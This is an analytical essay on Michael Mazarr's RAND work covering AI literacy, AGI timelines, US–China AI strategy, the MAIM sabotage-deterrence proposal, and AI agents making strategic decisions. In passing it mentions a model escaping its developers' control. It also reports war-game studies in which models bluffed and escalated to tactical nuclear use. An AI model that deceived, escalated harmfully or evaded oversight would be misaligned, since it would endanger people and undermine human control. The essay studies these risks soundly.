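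Mazarr sets a modest standard for public literacy in AI. He told RAND that after two and a half years of work on AI, he still can't explain important aspects of how large language models function. He advises people to learn the basic terms, try the models themselves and find out what their elected officials say about AI. Schools, employers and philanthropies can help. He also favors some government evaluation of models before release, partly so that Americans can see that someone is looking after their interests, although he recognizes that too much evaluation would constrain innovation.

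Mazarr expects most of the change to come from outside the federal government. Britain's reform movements usually combined popular activists, members of the elite who saw the need for change and prominent cultural figures. He thinks state and local governments, philanthropies, companies and individuals will have to do most of the work now, since nobody yet knows the right answers. In education, he proposes two to five years of experiments. Officials would agree on principles, such as more opportunity and agency for students, and let schools and teachers try different methods. Researchers would then collect data on the results.

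The trials of AI tutors show why this is sensible. A national rule based on the trial in Sierra Leone would have required AI tutors, while one based on Liu and colleagues might have banned them. But Britain's history supports a bottom-up approach less than Mazarr implies. The campaign against child labor got results when Parliament passed laws and, from 1833, paid inspectors to enforce them. Mazarr accepts that the federal government will eventually have to act. Local experiments can show a legislature what works, but a school district can't change how an AI company designs its models, and a city can't do much about a national fall in hiring.

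### If artificial general intelligence comes soon

This program may be too slow. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task people can. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, they would double six to fifteen times during Mazarr's two to five years of school experiments.

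Researchers already have trouble keeping up with changes to AI tutors. Google replaced the model behind its tutor during the nine-week Sierra Leone trial. Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened during the second year of the Tennessee trial and later redesigned it more broadly. A school board that reads such results may be deciding about a version that is no longer available.

AGI could also undermine the theory. If machines could supply most of the talent that nations now get from shared opportunity, a government might gain wealth and military power while its people contributed little, and having the best machines might matter more than having the best society. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, explores eight scenarios for how AGI might affect the world order. The report begins with the arrival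 of AGI, while Mazarr, who is not one of its authors, begins with society and does not assume that AGI will arrive by any particular date.

Mazarr concedes that time is short. The Industrial Revolution would have allowed 10 to 40 years to work out an answer on education, he says, but with AI "we don't have that much time." He wants the first serious discussions to take place over the next couple of years and complains that they have hardly begun. He also expects AI to change national power more slowly than the technology's capabilities improve. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that the effect may take longer than some enthusiasts claim, because the large gains depend on applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government and elsewhere. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest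 to a marathon of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use.

The Tennessee trial supports this reply, since students barely used a tutor that was free and one click away. But slow diffusion may protect people less from AI that replaces them. A tutor only helps students who choose to use it, while an employer can automate a task without persuading the worker who did it. The losses Mazarr fears could therefore arrive faster than the gains he hopes for.

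The forecast could still be wrong. The AI Futures Project bases it mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, and until November it had expected a later date. If AGI takes another decade, Mazarr's experiments will have time to influence policy. If it comes in 2027, the most useful parts of his program will be those that governments can carry out quickly, such as hiring people who understand AI and testing models before release.

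## AI strategy towards China, and AI as a maker of strategy

Social reform takes decades, and in the meantime the United States needs a policy toward China, its main rival in AI. In their 2025 report on national strategy, Mazarr and Agachi argue that the United States does not yet have a complete policy. Mazarr has since proposed a way to keep the rivalry stable as AI advances, and has considered what could happen if governments let AI make their strategy.

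### The missing national strategy

The three pillars of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, are faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centers, and American leadership abroad. In an annotated edition of the plan from CNAS (2025), a Washington policy institute, Janet Egan describes the third pillar as a change of direction. Earlier policy had relied mainly on restricting exports, while the plan promotes foreign sales of the whole range of American AI technology.

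Mazarr and Agachi see the plan as a wide-ranging set of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. They consider such steps critical but think they fall short of a national strategy. That would have to deal with the whole transition, including the possible arrival of AGI and of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks).

This is a little hard on the plan, which also has measures to speed up AI adoption and retrain workers. But the plan does not explain what the United States should do if AGI came suddenly or if China took the lead. When Harvard students debated whether the national AI strategy was sufficient, the organizers had to piece it together from four separate administration documents, according to the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. Even the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the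 administration, wanted more. Mahmood (2026) made its case in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, ten months after the plan came out. His reasons are more military than Mazarr's. He points out that AI systems can now find thousands of flaws in software that people thought was secure.

Mazarr and Agachi offer six archetypal strategies to widen the debate, rather than a single finished one. They then list several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever strategy the country adopts. Such steps make sense when nobody knows how fast AI will advance. But they can't settle the hardest choices, such as whether to sell advanced chips to China or slow down for the sake of safety, because supporters of different strategies disagree about them.

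In *A Bold Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (RAND, January 2026), Mazarr makes a more specific proposal that the United States pay for large-scale experiments that could leapfrog current technologies. For example, it would develop the successor to 5G instead of trying to beat the Chinese company Huawei at today's mobile networks. He suggests the same approach for semiconductors, renewable energy, advanced manufacturing and medical diagnosis. The proposal fits his belief in an active state, but it would be much less useful if China could copy each new generation of technology within months.

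### Whether a technical lead lasts

Hal Brands, the historian who edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), wants the United States to stay ahead because he thinks peace depends on it. "The bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage," he writes. In the same book, Mark Leonard predicts that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage." Many sellers would then offer models of similar quality, so owning the best one would bring little power. Leonard thinks the deeper contest is over whose idea of the human being gets built into the world's digital systems. Alnajar, who reviewed the book, notes that Brands expects first movers to be "eventually overtaken" but applies this only to America's rivals.

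The RAND paper that calls for a marathon of diffusion puts less weight on holding the lead. It criticizes national security officials for preparing for a sprint, in which the first country to build AGI wins and the race ends within a few years. In a marathon, the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely, even if someone else built the best model. Mazarr is closest to this view, since he treats the AI contest as mainly social, but he also insists that the United States must not fall decisively behind.

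The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that by the spring of 2026 the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three. The gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip export controls. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service through which developers access many companies' models, were Chinese. The figures show that developers who can easily switch will often choose a cheaper model, but OpenRouter's customers are a poor sample of all users because many large firms buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

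Some well-known American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb has used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on a Chinese base model. Their choices are good evidence for Leonard's argument, but they also show that diffusion can work against national advantage, because a cheap Chinese model may make an American firm more productive while also making it dependent on a Chinese supplier.

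American companies still make the strongest public models. Their lead may be longer than it appears from those models because, as Mahmood notes, companies hold back their best systems for fear of cyberattacks.

One reason for the narrow gap may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese firms may find it easier to follow American firms than to overtake them. The United States would then keep its lead but benefit less from it.

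The United States is certainly spending more on AI than China. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* cites Stanford figures that put private AI investment in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state money, so they exaggerate the difference. Even so, an American lead of a few months looks like a small return on the extra spending, unless the data centers later let Americans run AI on a much larger scale.

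A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself. The leading country would then pull further ahead each week, and might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage," which a Lowy Institute article explains as enough power for complete world domination. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls a lead of that size unlikely for either side, because it would take a breakthrough that the leader could keep to itself. The record of the past two years supports this, but people still did much of the research in that period, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when AI does most of it.

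### Stability on the way to superintelligence

The prospect of such a breakaway has led some strategists to propose threats of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project by secretly degrading the training of its models or physically attacking its data centers. Since every state knows this, none should try. The paper compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

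Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), rejects this plan. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, in which both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack kept the peace by making it pointless to strike first. MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

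His point about hundreds of targets is a stronger objection to bombing than to covert sabotage, which might need to spoil only one important training run. He also objects that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could block the attack. This assumes a sudden and overwhelming advantage, which he later says is unlikely. He may be accepting his opponents' premise only for the sake of argument, but the objection is weak for anyone who shares his view of the future.

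In that view, superintelligence will come through many small steps, with great gains in some fields and few in others. It will probably require new kinds of models and new ways of linking chips. Many of the benefits will take years to appear, because people have to test the discoveries and manufacture the products. No single moment would therefore allow one country to dominate the rest. Mazarr worries more about separate dangers that bombing a rival's data centers would do little to address, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI or a model that escapes its developers' control.

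He calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium." It has four parts:

- restraint and reassurance, including formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programs
- better intelligence on Chinese progress and on signs of misuse or loss of control
- enough investment in AI, and in the society that uses it, to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience, which he considers the most important part, from stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery to the protection of data centers

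Brands expects stability from American superiority, while Mazarr expects it from each side's confidence that the other cannot subjugate it. Experiments and war games that Jacquelyn Schneider summarizes in Brands's book bear on both views. She finds that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence." If so, a frightened China is less likely to attack than MAIM's supporters suppose, which supports Mazarr's view. But reassurance mainly reduces fear. It would do less to restrain a government that feels sure of winning, and a large American lead might make Washington feel that way.

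Two parts of Mazarr's plan could also conflict. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese programs and to hide and disperse its own AI infrastructure. If China hid and dispersed its own, American intelligence would get worse. The superpowers managed a similar problem in the Cold War by hiding their missile submarines at sea but letting satellites count them in port. Nobody has found an equally simple way to count AI capability, since the same data center can train a dangerous model or serve an online shop.

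The plan depends most of all on gradual progress. Mazarr recognizes that perceptions could matter as much as the facts, but he offers some reassurance, since most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long contest over applications and open models rather than an approaching defeat. A sudden breakthrough could change their minds. Resilience is better suited to that case than the rest of the plan, because secure networks and working backups are useful however fast AI advances. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a whole strategy on this point in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as it can.

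### When AI makes the moves

In all of the strategies so far, human leaders have made the decisions. In *AI as Strategist*, a chapter in the Brands collection, Mazarr (2026) imagines a world in which AI agents make most of these decisions. Each government's agents judge what other countries intend and look for an advantage, and most of their moves respond to moves chosen by other countries' agents. Leaders could step in, but they are often afraid to because the contest runs faster than they can think.

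The chapter opens with Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where one agent claimed to know 50,000 ways to end civilization. The forum is a vivid opening example but poor evidence. Mazarr acknowledges that some of the posters were people posing as agents, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* warns that it's often unclear whether a post came from an agent, a prankster or a person's careful prompting. The agents were also chatting and had no country's interests to defend.

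In his own trials, Mazarr gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them react to one another's moves, and then had them discuss the lessons. The models traded moves at a relentless pace, which suggested to him a world where agents make dozens of moves a day, probing for an advantage. Exchanges could spiral toward conflict even when the models recognized the risk of escalation. He calls this evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because he used only a few models and fairly few scenarios.

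The finding about pace is the weaker of the two, because the researcher largely sets the pace by choosing when to prompt the model. Outside a game, agents could move as fast as the models do with cyberattacks, messages or sanctions, but a fleet would still take days to cross an ocean. The models' discussion of the lessons is also of limited use, because a model's account of its behavior may not match what it does in the next game.

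Other researchers have tested escalation more systematically. In the 2026 study *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn a model announced its intentions and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

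Payne's results support Mazarr's fear of escalation, and the effect of deadlines suggests that machines, like people, make more dangerous decisions under time pressure. The results don't show that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The models played fictional states in a game with winners and losers, no lives were at stake, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

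In an earlier study, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Newer models may behave better or worse. The study's design is still the right one, because a government choosing an AI adviser needs to know how it compares with the people it would replace.

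### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

Mazarr partly accepts the objection that no president would let a machine decide on war. He says leaders may be too arrogant and too unsure of the results to give up the final say. But he thinks they could lose control unintentionally through what he calls "cognitive surrender," in which people faced with exhausting and uncertain problems leave the judgment to AI. A president who approves every recommendation keeps the formal power to refuse but no longer uses it.

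In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways that existing AI could influence a decision to go to war. An automated defense might start a conflict by itself, for example by responding to a cyberattack. Or a system might advise leaders, who would still decide. Erskine and Miller expect leaders to give the advice too much weight because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output. A fluent chatbot makes this worse, since it seems to be reasoning about the truth when, in their view, it is only predicting likely words. They may be underestimating current models, but leaders could also defer too much to a machine that reasons well.

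Experiments with ordinary people support the idea of surrender. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and the chance to consult a chatbot that they had sometimes set up to be wrong. People did much better than usual when the chatbot was right and clearly worse when it was wrong. They caught more of its errors when they earned money for correct answers and learned immediately how they had done. Heads of government have a lot at stake, but they seldom get quick feedback. It may take years to learn whether a threat or a concession worked, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out.

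Unlike people in an experiment, presidents also have a large staff whose members argue with each other. This should protect them, but only while the staff think for themselves. If the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies all put the question to the same model, their agreement will look like independent confirmation even though they are all repeating the model's opinion.

AI is already entering such staff work. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe how an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada took on the job of building courses of action, the alternative plans that officers put before a commander. Erskine and Miller list agreements from late 2024 under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defense and intelligence work. This is evidence that the military uses AI, but not that commanders have surrendered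 their judgment to it. To test for that, researchers would have to record how often commanders reject the machine's plans, and whether they reject the bad ones.

Mazarr does not treat human judgment as a reliable standard either. *Leap of Faith* (2019), his book on the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, describes senior officials drifting into a war without properly debating whether to fight it. After the September 11 attacks, they came to see removing Saddam Hussein as a moral duty, which made the consequences seem irrelevant. They gave little serious thought to who would govern Iraq afterward, although they had more than a year to deliberate and no AI was speeding up the decision.

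An AI adviser could have helped by asking the questions that officials avoided. But good analysis of Iraq was available in 2003, including American intelligence warnings about the difficulties of an occupation, and leaders largely ignored it. Leaders who ignore unwelcome advice from experts can also ignore it from a machine, or keep rewording the question until they get an answer they like. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns that AI could bring a crisis of overconfidence to nuclear affairs, and according to Schneider's research, overconfidence is one of the likelier causes of a first strike. The Iraq case suggests that leaders might defer to a machine most readily when it agrees with them.

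Governments have so far set a firm limit on AI only for the last step of escalation, the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. The pledge does not cover the sanctions, cyberattacks and troop movements that could bring two countries to that point, and Mazarr expects the agents to make those moves.
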